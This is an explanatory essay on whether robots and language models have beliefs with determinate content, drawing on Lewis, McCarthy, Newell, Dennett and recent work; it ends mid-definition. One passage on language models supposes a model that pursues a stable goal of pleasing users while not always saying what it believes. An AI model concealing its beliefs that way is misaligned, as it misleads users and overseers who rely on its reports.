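# Whether robots' beliefs and knowledge have definite content, and what theory could ground them

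## What it would take for a robot to believe one definite thing

People often describe machines in mental terms, saying that a robot believes the door is shut, a program knows a password, or a system is wondering what to do. Philosophers call belief, knowledge and desire *propositional attitudes*, because each is a stance towards something that can be true or false. The *content* of a mental state is what it presents as being so, which for the belief that the door is shut is that the door is shut. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a machine can have such states, and what would give them one content rather than another. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems now face the same questions.

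Suppose a small delivery robot in an office corridor has a range sensor on its front that measures the distance to whatever is ahead. When something is within 0.5 m, the program sets one bit of memory, F, to 1. While F is 1, the robot turns back and takes another route. Someone watching it turn would say it believes the corridor is blocked.

That interpretation is natural, but at least three other contents fit the same bit. F might mean that something is within half a metre. It might mean only that the sensor's reading is below a threshold, which is a fact about the robot rather than the corridor. Or it might mean that trying to keep going will fail. Ordinarily all of these are true together, so nobody has a reason to choose between them. In unusual conditions, some can be true while others are false.

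| What happens (F is 1 each time) | Reading is below threshold | Something is within half a metre | Corridor is blocked | Going on will fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door stands 0.4 m ahead | true | true | true | true |
| An electrical fault lowers the reading in an empty corridor | true | false | false | false |
| A party balloon drifts past at 0.4 m | true | true | false | false |
| The same balloon, and a motor about to burn out | true | true | false | true |

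The robot turns back in every row, but whether it has made a mistake depends on which column gives the content of F. In the row with the electrical fault, the robot is mistaken if it believes that something is near, but not if its state concerns only its own reading. So the columns differ in more than wording. F has *determinate* content if the facts fix one of these contents (or some other) as the right one, and the puzzle is which facts could do that.

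### Why the programmer's label does not settle it

The obvious place to look is the source code. Suppose the programmer called the bit CORRIDOR_BLOCKED. Doesn't that answer the question?

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, warned against this move in 1976. He complained that AI researchers give pieces of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics", and thereby assume what they ought to show. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his remedy, which is to call the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone is still convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short web summary that shares its title with McDermott's paper, describes the fault as naming things for what one would like the program to do instead of what it does.

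We can apply McDermott's test to the corridor robot by renaming CORRIDOR_BLOCKED to G0034. The sensor and the threshold stay the same, and the robot still turns back. The same would be true if a colleague then renamed the symbol LOW_READING. If the label fixed the content, each renaming would change what the robot believes, even though nothing else about the robot had changed.

The label does record something, namely what the programmer had in mind. That gives the bit *borrowed content*, the kind that ink marks have because readers take them to stand for things. Borrowed content is useful for debugging, but it leaves open whether F is about anything apart from the people who read the code. (A machine's design history might still matter in another way, by fixing what its parts are for. That would be an argument about functions, and the name would carry no weight in it.)

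McDermott puts the burden of proof on the researcher, who begs the question "until proven innocent". This allows that some program might deserve the mental words used to describe it. Mitchell considers the reply that such words are only shorthand. When the lead researcher on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, said that it "thought it would win", he surely knew that it had no human sort of thoughts. She answers that the shorthand still misleads the public and can shape how experts themselves think about their systems.

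### Four questions in one

"Does the robot believe the corridor is blocked?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

The robot may not have the attitude of belief at all. The sensor sets F and the motors respond to it, so F could as easily be an order to turn back as a report of what lies ahead. This difference also matters in larger systems. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI system might believe that a war has occurred or might have a war as its goal. These two attitudes to the same proposition have very different consequences.

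The question of content is what the robot believes, if it believes anything, and the question of determinacy is whether any fact makes that content the right one. Someone can hold that the robot has a belief but deny that there is a fact about which belief it is, or hold that F has a definite content but refuse to call it a belief. Chalmers makes room for the second view with generalized propositional attitudes, a category that covers the models and goals of systems which may have no minds (even a thermostat, he thinks, plausibly has some). He also suspects that disputes over which systems *really* believe are partly verbal, because several different notions share the word. He may well be right, but even if we call F a model or a representation, it still needs a column in the table above.

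The last question is what evidence could show that a robot believes one definite thing. We can't start by collecting data and use it to answer the other three questions, because researchers disagree about what the data would be. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that there is no consensus on how to settle disputes over whether language models reason or understand, and that people's often unstated assumptions about representation and attitudes determine which evidence they count as relevant.

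All four questions are about the robot itself. In *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, Datteri (2024) asks a related question about the person describing the robot: what makes it true that John *attributes* to a robot the belief that some object is a toy horse? Datteri rejects the answer that John has the capacity to reflect on the robot's mental states, because John would have the same capacity if he attributed the belief that the object is a toy zebra. The same test works on theories of the robot's own beliefs. The robot has a sensor and responds sensibly to it whichever column of the table is correct, so this fact cannot make one of the columns correct.

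### Indeterminacy, ignorance and vagueness

Suppose the robot arrives in a sealed case and nobody outside the factory knows whether its threshold is 0.5 m or 0.6 m. This is ignorance, because the threshold has a definite value that we could find by opening the case. Its content would be *indeterminate* if all the facts together still favoured no single content. Philosophers have long discussed a similar claim about people, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes as the view that no one assignment of meanings and beliefs to a speaker is uniquely correct.

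Vagueness is a different problem, and mostly harmless. A corridor half full of boxes is neither clearly blocked nor clearly open, and a person's belief that a corridor is blocked is vague in the same way. Nobody concludes that the person has no definite belief. The rivals for F, however, differ in cases that are not borderline. In the example of the faulty sensor, the reading is clearly low and the corridor is clearly empty.

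The robot with the faulty sensor can believe that the empty corridor is blocked, but it cannot know this, because only what is true can be known. Most people would also say that knowledge takes more than a belief that happens to be true. Because knowledge requires truth, whether a robot knows something depends directly on whether its belief has definite content. When the balloon drifts past, F is true on one account of its content and false on another. Unless the facts determine which account is right, we cannot say whether the robot meets even the truth requirement.

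A person who wonders whether the corridor is blocked has a question in mind, and a question is neither true nor false. F is always 0 or 1, never undecided, so a robot that wondered would need something more, perhaps a state that makes it stop and take fresh readings until it has an answer. Computer scientists have formal definitions of both knowing and wondering, but the ordinary difference is enough to show that one bit cannot represent what all three verbs describe.

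### Solving for the rest

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed the general problem about a man called Karl. The starting point is P, the whole truth about Karl as a physical system. P includes how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, what causes what, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. The task is to "solve for the rest", namely Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences.

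Lewis used an imaginary knower who has all of P to ask how the facts in P determine the facts about what Karl believes. He was explicit that he was not offering a method for finding out about Karl. He assumed that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believe. If what Karl believes is indeterminate in some respect, that is because P does not settle it.

An interpreter needs principles that connect beliefs and desires with evidence and behaviour. Lewis listed six, and two of them apply to a machine without speech. The first is that the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl, the subject in Lewis's example, should give him good reasons for what his body does. The second is that they should be ones we think he ought to have, given his evidence. The corridor robot has no language, so the interpreter has no meanings to work out. That alone does not rule out interpreting the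 robot, because in Lewis's preferred method the interpreter assigns beliefs and desires first and treats speech as one more piece of behaviour.

Lewis later decided that he had set the problem too narrowly. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) discusses a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular number stored in register 17 because of the causal role that state plays in calculators of that model. Suppose that in one defective calculator the state plays a different role. Lewis thinks that this calculator, when it is in that state, still has the number in register 17. By the same reasoning, a corridor robot with a broken wire between F and the motors could still believe that the corridor is blocked, since F plays its usual role in the other robots of that make. The drawback is that what one machine believes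 depends partly on what goes on in others. It may also be unclear which kind a machine belongs to, which Lewis admitted was another source of indeterminacy.

Lewis readily accepted some indeterminacy. Sometimes no assignment of attitudes satisfies every principle, and different compromises do about equally well, as with his example of a compulsive thief's confused desires. But he did not accept that two conflicting assignments could both fit all the principles perfectly. If anyone proved that this could happen, he wrote, they would have proved that we had not yet found all the principles. He presented this as an article of faith, labelled "Credo", and someone who finds the four columns equally good has no obligation to share it. The postscripts say what follows if the best interpretations tie. We can credit Karl with only what the tied interpretations agree on or, more daringly, with everything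 that any of them assigns. Both options are a problem for the robot, because the first leaves it with almost no belief and the second gives it four where we had hoped for one.

Chalmers restates the task for computational systems as solving for a system's propositional attitudes, given the algorithm it runs, its computational states and the relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The environment must be included because the same program can deal with different things in different places. If the robot's sensor and circuit board were attached to a car-park barrier, F would go to 1 for cars.

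Lewis's knower was fictional, since nobody has all of P for a human being. Chalmers observes that people can come close to having all the algorithmic facts about AI systems. For the corridor robot they have every one, because the part that matters is a comparison and a branch. The robot is a good example because there is no undiscovered mechanism that could settle what F's content is. But we might still lack a principle for deriving content from mechanism, so failing to work out F's content does not prove that it is indeterminate.

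### Information, use and a complete theory

Philosophers have proposed many such principles, and Chalmers sorts most of them into two kinds. An *information principle* holds that a state represents what it carries information about, that is, what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On this view, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when edges of a given orientation are present. *Reading McDermott* (Akman, 2003), a review of a later book by the McDermott who warned about labels, quotes a causal version of the idea: if symbols denote anything, it is because the right kind of causal chain connects them to it. A *use principle* instead holds that a state represents X, roughly, when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

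The information principle and the use principle support different contents for F. F correlates with something being within half a metre, and correlates better with a reading below the threshold, since that correlation holds even when the sensor is faulty. F makes the robot abandon the route, which is sensible if the corridor is blocked or going on will fail. The information principle therefore supports the contents in the left half of the table and the use principle those in the right half, but neither, as it stands, determines which of the two contents on its side is right. Chalmers reports a wide belief that neither approach is complete alone, because information works well for perception and badly for abstract notions such as democracy, while use works better for abstract notions but often leaves several contents possible. Many theories now appeal to both, but this helps with F only if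 the combined theory also specifies which principle takes priority when they conflict.

A complete *theory of content*, or psychosemantics, would give the conditions under which a system has a given attitude to a given content, in physical or computational terms and without relying on a programmer's label. Combined with full knowledge of a machine, it should yield what Chalmers calls a thought log, a running list of the system's attitudes. His sample log for a chess program includes the goal of winning the game and the judgment, held with 0.8 confidence, that a certain queen move will win. The corridor robot's log might have a single line, and the theory would have to fill it in or explain why it can't be filled in.

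A theory of content would also have to allow for *misrepresentation*, in which a state presents something as so when it is not. Chalmers, discussing a proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, treats this more as a test that any such theory should pass than as a principle for finding content. The test is awkward for the most cautious interpretation of F, on which it means only that the sensor reading is below the threshold. F is then wrong only when the robot gets the comparison wrong, so a robot that flees an empty corridor because of a faulty sensor has made no error in what it believes. That may be true of so simple a machine, but then the onlooker who said it wrongly believed the corridor was blocked was not describing its belief.

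Nobody has a complete theory, and Chalmers allows that one may be impossible. Even if we had one, we might be unable to work out some of a system's attitudes. For instance, what the system believes might sometimes depend on whether its program ever halts, which no general procedure can decide. Chalmers thinks we can probably develop partial theories that cover certain systems or certain attitudes.

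## The view that a belief is whatever best explains a machine's behaviour

Even without a complete theory of content, we can compare interpretations of a machine and ask which is best. According to *interpretationism*, for a system to believe something is just for ascribing that belief to it to be part of the best explanation of what it does. For example, a robot might believe that a corridor is blocked because that belief best explains why it turned back. We wouldn't also have to find something inside the robot that is the belief.

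In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) applied a version of this idea to machines. He called it *legitimate* to ascribe a mental quality to a machine if doing so tells us the same thing about the machine as it would tell us about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, or mend or improve it. An ascription can be legitimate but hardly useful. Mental descriptions are easiest to apply to machines whose workings we know, such as thermostats, but they are most useful when we know little about how a machine works.

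McCarthy argued that talk of belief is useful even to someone who has a machine's full program listing, because we usually can't observe the program's current state, and a simulation may run a billion times too slowly. In one of his examples, a user complains that a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, won't run his program. The system may believe that he doesn't want to run, that he has just run, or that he has used up his quota. Someone can often test these hypotheses with very little knowledge of how the system works.

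McCarthy also thought that belief has meaning only within a rough theory that connects it with goals and actions, and cannot be defined more precisely than that theory allows. He gave the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One thinks the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other blames where he put his weight. After watching a film, they agree that the first was right. They can do so because they share a theory of skiing in which one can change the bend of the knees and hold everything else fixed, even if no single physical state of the world corresponds to that change. Similarly, "the robot would have gone on if it had not believed the corridor was blocked" can be definitely true within a theory that lets us change one belief at a time.

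### Judging interpretations as wholes

If we know how a particular machine is built, we can define a predicate B(s, p), which means "in state s the machine believes p". For the corridor robot, s might be the state in which F is 1, and p the sentence "The corridor is blocked". We choose the language of p, and the machine need not contain any sentences of that language, so the method also applies to dogs and corporations.

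Such a predicate works for one machine. A general definition would be a predicate B(W, M, s, p) that covered any machine M in any world W. McCarthy thought it impossible to give one, but he had no proof and hoped that logicians would find a theorem to support him. He pointed out that engineers can build the same information-processing system out of relays, neurons or logic gates, so we cannot tell from physics alone which such systems exist. In his view, the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that no physical description could define an artificial man's mental states ruled out only a general definition of this first kind.

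His alternative was to test interpretations with a predicate, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a "good" notion of belief for machine M in world W. β is *second-order* because one of its arguments, B, is itself a predicate. A good B ascribes the beliefs we think M would have, which can be false, so the test allows for misrepresentation. It does not guarantee that any B will pass, or that only one will.

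*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* lists seven criteria for a good belief predicate B and applies them to a thermostat. The thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. The simplest interpretation gives it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK.

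| Criterion | What makes an interpretation better | The thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The beliefs include obvious consequences of one another | It does no reasoning, so there is little to include |
| Change | New beliefs follow from old ones or come from messages or observations, and do not change too fast | Its beliefs come from observing the temperature |
| Consistency | The beliefs conflict as little as possible | They do not conflict |
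| Rationality | The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | It controls the heat in line with its one goal |
| Communication | What the machine asserts is among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying | It sends commands to the furnace |
| Introspection | Where needed, the machine has beliefs about its own beliefs | It has none |
| Economy | The beliefs are few and change little, while still accounting for what the machine does | It has three possible beliefs |

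The economy criterion can also be stated formally. One way of ascribing beliefs, B1, is better than another, B2, if B1 ascribes only some of the beliefs that B2 does but accounts for every output and change of state that B2 accounts for. This keeps us from ascribing beliefs to a stone, because we don't need beliefs to explain anything a stone does.

### What the thermostat does and does not believe

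The interpretation passes, but McCarthy admitted that it brings only a "modest intellectual benefit", since anyone can understand a thermostat without it. It is more helpful for thermostats in general, because they measure and represent temperature in many different ways while the three beliefs stay the same. He also denied that a thermostat has any opinion on whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

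He did not think the thermostat had the concept "too cold" either. The sentence "The room is too cold" has separate words for the room and the degree of cold, and he wrote that this internal structure "is a part of our language, not its". So when we use the sentence to describe the thermostat's state, we should not expect each word to correspond to a part of the thermostat. This also helps with the corridor robot. F is a single bit, and the four candidate sentences for describing it use concepts such as *corridor* and *sensor*, none of which the robot needs to have. But the sentences are also true in different circumstances, and that difference remains however little of their structure we ascribe to the robot.

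McCarthy considered a second interpretation of the thermostat, on which it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He found it unclear which interpretation was better. The three simple beliefs do better on the economy criterion, but the second interpretation is more helpful if we want to allow for errors in the thermometer. He also calls the signal to the furnace a message that the room is too cold in one passage and a command in another, which is the same uncertainty between report and order that we met with F.

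A thermostat can no longer do anything about the cold if someone cuts its wires to the furnace. McCarthy still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone fix it. He argued that we may describe the parts as a broken temperature control system and not merely as a collection of parts. Lewis later made much the same argument about a defective calculator.

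### When good interpretations disagree

β applies to whole interpretations, so it does not directly determine whether a machine has a particular belief. McCarthy therefore added the rule that a machine in state s believes p exactly when B(s, p) is true for every "reasonably good" interpretation B, meaning every B for which β(W, M, B) holds.

The rule builds tolerance of indeterminacy into the definition. Each B gives a definite yes or no for every sentence, but several conflicting B's can pass the test, and nobody has to choose one of them as correct. If they all ascribe p, the machine believes p. If they disagree about p, it does not count as believing p, although it may still believe other things. Lewis later treated the same policy as a fallback for ties, whereas McCarthy made it part of what belief is. (The rule does need one small repair. If no B is good, then "every good B ascribes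 p" is true of any p at all, and the machine would believe everything. We have to add that at least one B passes.)

Under this rule, relaxing the standard for a good interpretation leaves the machine with fewer beliefs, because more B's pass and they have less in common.

For the corridor robot, the criterion about change favours observations of the environment, which counts against the content "the reading is below the threshold". "Something is within half a metre" explains why the robot turns back only if the robot also believes that nearby things will stop it, and the economy criterion counts against this extra belief. Suppose, then, that only "the corridor is blocked" and "going on will fail" remain. A blocked corridor obviously means that going on will fail, so by the first criterion an interpretation that ascribes "the corridor is blocked" should also ascribe "going on will fail". Both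 good interpretations then include "going on will fail", so by McCarthy's rule the robot believes it.

This answer is definite, but I don't think anyone should be very confident in it, because it depends on how we weigh criteria that McCarthy deliberately left vague. If the interpretation about nearby objects also meets those criteria, then "going on will fail" is no longer common to all the good interpretations. The answer is also odd if a balloon drifts past just as the motor is about to burn out. The robot would then be right that going on will fail, but for a reason its sensor can't detect.

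McCarthy saw a similar danger for a more sophisticated kind of program, which he had first proposed in 1959. It stores explicit sentences in a logical language, draws inferences from them, and does what it concludes will advance its goals. We would expect a good B to ascribe to the program the sentences that its designers put in. "We would be somewhat embarassed", he wrote, if "an entirely different set of beliefs" passed the test equally well. Only the beliefs common to both sets would then count, so the program might not believe the sentences in its own memory.

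He could have added a criterion that favours explicitly stored sentences, but someone would still have to explain what those sentences mean. McDermott's warning about labels applies to a stored formula such as *Blocked(corridor)* as much as to a variable name.

McCarthy thought the danger was small in practice. He wrote that for systems of practical interest there "probably won't be radically different equally 'good' ascriptions", just as a long cryptogram almost never has two different solutions. He argued that if there were such rivals, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities when we ascribe beliefs to people we know. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because rival interpretations that agree in all ordinary situations would cause no noticeable ambiguity, and the four contents of F agree whenever a locked door stands in the way.

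### How real the ascribed beliefs are

McCarthy's belief predicate B applies to a machine's internal states, and he criticised definitions that mention only what a system does or would do. A person can, for example, think someone thick-headed and be too polite to say so. He asked readers to imagine a behaviourist trying to understand a computer without postulating a memory or an arithmetic unit, and cited the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in support of looking at a robot's structure. But when the best interpretation ascribes a belief to a state, is the belief a feature of the machine or only a way of talking about it?

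In his draft notes *Ascriptionism* (1983), McCarthy leaned towards the second answer. He proposed regarding a mental phenomenon such as belief "as an ascription rather than as an intrinsic property". A child with no definition of thinking says "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand" because this explains more of the dog's behaviour than a description of what the dog saw or a prediction of its next move. McCarthy concluded that researchers should study how belief relates to wants and intentions in common cases where almost everyone agrees, and that looking for the exact limits of the concept was "useless pedantry".

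The notes are in some tension with the earlier paper. In the 1979 paper, the thermostat's beliefs are legitimate even though ascribing them is unnecessary. In the 1983 notes, entities have mental properties "only in the sense that they can usefully be ascribed them", which makes the thermostat's beliefs doubtful. McCarthy also compared belief to entropy and momentum, which physicists ascribe because they are useful but generally take to be real. His advice to avoid borderline cases does not remove the problem about content, which arises even where everyone agrees that a system has beliefs.

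Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, was more of a realist. Computer scientists describe the same machine at several levels, such as electrical circuits, logic circuits and programs. In 1982 Newell proposed a further level above the program, the *knowledge level*, where the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. (By knowledge he meant roughly what philosophers call belief.) The only law at this level is the principle of rationality, that if an agent knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle.

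Newell's definition relies on ascription as heavily as McCarthy's does, but Newell insisted that computer levels are part of nature and do not exist only in the mind of the observer. He argued that most physical systems cannot be described at the higher levels. Not every electronic circuit can be described as a logic circuit, for example, so when one can, that is a fact about the circuit. He proposed the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could be wrong.

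Newell was less of a realist about particular items of knowledge. He thought that no physical structure in the machine *is* the knowledge, since there is no limit to what a capable agent might work out about even a single chess position, and a finite structure could not hold all of it. The program holds a representation from which the agent can generate what it needs. Newell also accepted that the knowledge level often fails to determine what an agent will do. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess must direct her lover to one of two doors. One hides a tiger, and the other hides a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. We could know everything the princess knows and wants and still be unable to work out which door she chose. None of this decides between two contents for F that predict the same behaviour, since any ascription that works meets Newell's definition.

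The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the same practice as a *stance*, a strategy for prediction. From the physical stance, we predict the corridor robot's behaviour from its voltages and masses. From the design stance, we assume it works as its designers intended. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. McCarthy found Dennett's early account very similar to his own but thought it ascribed too much to chess programs. He pointed out that their beliefs were almost all about particular positions, and that none of the programs could represent a general statement about the weaknesses of a position.

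In a later paper, *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended what he called a mild realism about beliefs. He compared them to centres of gravity, abstract points that nobody could find by taking an object apart but that physicists have good reason to take seriously. To explain what makes a pattern real, he used a picture of 900 dots, in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones to form bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a few dots are wrong, stating the rule and listing the exceptions is still shorter. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until this description is no shorter than the full list of dots. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

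That last condition makes Dennett more of a realist than McCarthy was in 1983, since the pattern exists even if nobody ever finds it useful. But he assumes less about what is inside the machine than McCarthy did in 1979, because he looks for the pattern in observable behaviour. Dennett placed himself between Jerry Fodor, who thought that a pattern of belief must be a pattern of structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, who thought that the pattern depends entirely on the observer. A real pattern does not have to predict everything. In chess, Dennett noted, the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety per cent of an opponent's legal moves.

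In the four situations described earlier, the corridor robot turned back every time. The rule "it turns back when the reading is below the threshold" has no exceptions there. "When something is within half a metre" has one, "when going on will fail" has two, and "when the corridor is blocked" has three. The first rule therefore gives the shortest description, but it least resembles a belief about the corridor. Over an ordinary week of locked doors, though, all four rules would be much shorter than a complete log of the robot's movements. By this test, all four patterns are real, and we still have to decide which of them is the robot's belief.

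### Language models that coin names and change their answers

Large language models, which learn to predict the next word in text, are a harder case than thermostats because they produce so much behaviour to explain. Instead of crediting them with beliefs, we can regard them as a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call their version of this view *bibliotechnism*. They show that it can explain how a new sentence from a model gets its meaning from the human sentences the model learned from, provided that the model is sensitive to what makes those sentences intelligible.

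New names are harder to explain. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person, and state some facts using the name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody in the training data had used it for him. In a second task, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. These names are even harder to explain because the things they name did not exist until the model made them.

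Lederman and Mahowald consider whether people's intentions could supply the reference. The intentions of the people who rated the model's answers during training might do so, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without this training could do the task well enough. The model's builders might have wanted it for something else, such as measuring how probable sentences are, and a random process with no intentions could have produced the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising source, but a theory that lets readers supply meaning tends to assign it too freely. For example, it would give meaning to a frog's croak before rain if the croak happened to sound like the word "rain". They do not claim to have ruled out every such theory.

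If a model has beliefs and intentions, it can introduce a name in the way that people do. Interpretationists decide whether it has them by asking whether they best explain its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power to make predictions in many independently specified circumstances, and its tractability, meaning how easy it is to derive the predictions. Explaining an apple's fall by its "desire to fall" is easy but has no power, since we have no independent way of saying when the apple has the desire. Attributing beliefs to a model has more power. If a user tells it that Lu is a professor of French history, we can predict that it will describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. Beliefs can also explain what a model says after it invents a fact. A model that wrongly states that Lu teaches at Harvard may go on to place Lu's office in Cambridge.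 But if a model gave wildly inconsistent answers about everything, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

I think this is a reasonable case that such models have attitudes, if interpretationism is true. It is less clear that those attitudes would have definite content. Lederman and Mahowald mention that the model might intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, or to whatever "Robespierre" refers to, which would be an intention partly about a word. Either intention explains the text about the Committee of Public Safety, and their argument does not require them to choose between the two.

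Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about whether the attitudes exist. They stress that beliefs and desires come together, because a belief is partly a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A system could therefore carry a lot of information about the world but behave in too disorganised a way to believe anything. They do not think it matters that a model's actions consist mostly of text, since a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs. They are also impressed by coding agents, which are language models that break a programming task into steps, write and test code over many files, and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to describe these agents as having beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification.

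Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the more serious difficulty. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its actions as means to one set of goals. Coding agents have related problems, because their goals come from a user's prompt and the agents Goldstein and Levinstein describe start each session with no memory of earlier sessions.

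Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. The second is that there is one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the differences arise because it does not always say what it believes. They do not choose between these replies, and they call for more research on how far a model's plans stay the same when the prompt changes.

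Both replies would make it harder to say what a model believes. An agent that lasts for one conversation gives an interpreter little behaviour to go on, so more interpretations will fit. The second reply uses the exception in McCarthy's communication criterion, which lets us set aside what a machine asserts if we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. If we do that freely, its assertions no longer rule out many interpretations. An interpretationist who uses these replies to defend the claim that the model has beliefs may have to accept that few of those beliefs have definite content.

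### Thermostats, lookup tables and the charge of generosity

Many philosophers think this approach attributes beliefs too readily. In 1980 John Searle cited McCarthy's claim that thermostats can have beliefs as a reason to reject it. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false.

McCarthy said that he defended the thermostat's beliefs "partly as a provocation". A less provocative reply is that he ascribed very little to it. He treated each mental quality separately, so a machine with a belief about the temperature need not have feelings, self-awareness or anything else we associate with a mind. He also found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, so complexity is not what matters. Lederman and Mahowald add that many views, including some unrelated to interpretationism, credit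 spiders and fish with beliefs. This will not persuade someone who shares Searle's starting point, because Searle objects to the thermostat having even one belief.

Interpretationists can also deny that a thermostat has beliefs. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, whether an explanation is good enough may depend on how it compares with the alternatives, and the mechanical explanation of a thermostat is accurate, powerful and just as easy to use as one that appeals to beliefs. But whether something has beliefs then seems to depend on what the person explaining its behaviour finds easy. This raises the question of whether our neighbours would stop having beliefs if we could do the physics in our heads.

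In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy imagined robots that live inside Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. The robots know the rule and the initial state of their whole world, but they cannot calculate the future before it arrives, because a robot that could predict its own behaviour could then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and goals to the others. So anyone who lives in the world they are trying to predict needs such ascriptions, even with complete knowledge of its physics. Dennett has a better answer for an observer outside the grid whose fast computer makes the ascriptions unnecessary, since a pattern that shortens the description is there whether or not anyone needs to use it.

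Ned Block raised a harder problem in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person for that hour, but Block thought it obvious that the only intelligence it showed was that of its programmers. If he is right, whether something thinks depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

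Lederman and Mahowald discuss a simpler case, the early chatbot ELIZA. They argue that even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, the hypothesis that it is a lookup table would predict its mistakes better than the hypothesis that it has beliefs. This argument does not apply to Block's machine, which makes no mistakes during the hour. Its table is also too large to be a tractable explanation. If each of thirty remarks could be any of a thousand sensible ones, the table would have to list 10^90 conversations, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The belief hypothesis does rather well by their three standards for that hour.

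An interpretationist can point out that the belief hypothesis fails after the hour ends, because something that believes Lu teaches French history should still have things to say about Lu when Block's machine has run out of stored replies. But the verdict then depends on the size of the table, and Block could always imagine a larger one. The interpretationist can also reply that nobody could build such a machine, so in practice an hour of good conversation is strong evidence that something better than a table produced it. That seems right about evidence, but a definition of belief must also give the correct answer for machines that are merely possible.

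McCarthy's version doesn't exclude Block's machine either, even though B applies to internal states. Under his criteria, we can map those states to beliefs in any way that makes the result consistent, economical and rational. Each position in Block's table corresponds to a particular conversation so far, so we could assign it the beliefs a sensible speaker would have at that point. To exclude the machine, we would need a further requirement on how one state causes the next.

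## The view that knowledge is what a machine's state guarantees

Computer scientists have a definition of knowledge on which, roughly, a machine in a certain internal state knows that p if it could not be in that state unless p were true. If a fuel gauge reads empty only when the tank is empty, then by this definition a gauge that reads empty knows that the tank is empty. Applying the definition doesn't require weighing consistency, economy and rationality, as an interpretationist must to decide what a machine believes.

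The idea comes from philosophical logic. In his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, Jaakko Hintikka treated a person as knowing that p when p is true in every possible situation compatible with what the person knows. This looks circular, since we need to know what she knows before we can list the situations. With a machine, we can instead list the situations in which it would be in its current internal state. *Common knowledge revisited* traces this general approach to ascribing knowledge back to work in the 1980s by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, and by Stanley Rosenschein.

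Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, proposed analyzing a machine's knowledge by how its state relates to the state of its environment over time. The analyst, not the machine, uses logic to describe this relation. Researchers at the time mostly thought that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from other stored sentences, which Rosenschein called a very limited conception. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a short web summary of the research that followed, explains that a designer describes an agent in a logic of knowledge and then compiles the description into a digital circuit without symbolic expressions. The machine can therefore know things without storing any formula, so nobody has to explain what a stored formula such as *Blocked(corridor)* means.

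### Runs, local states and the formula

The exact definition needs a few terms, which *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) sets out. A *global state* is a snapshot of the machine and its surroundings at one instant. A *run* gives a global state for each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it is one complete possible history. A *system* is the set of runs that count as possible. A *point* (r, m) is moment m of run r. At every point the machine has a *local state*, s(r, m), which captures the information it has there. If K p stands for "the machine knows that p", the definition is:

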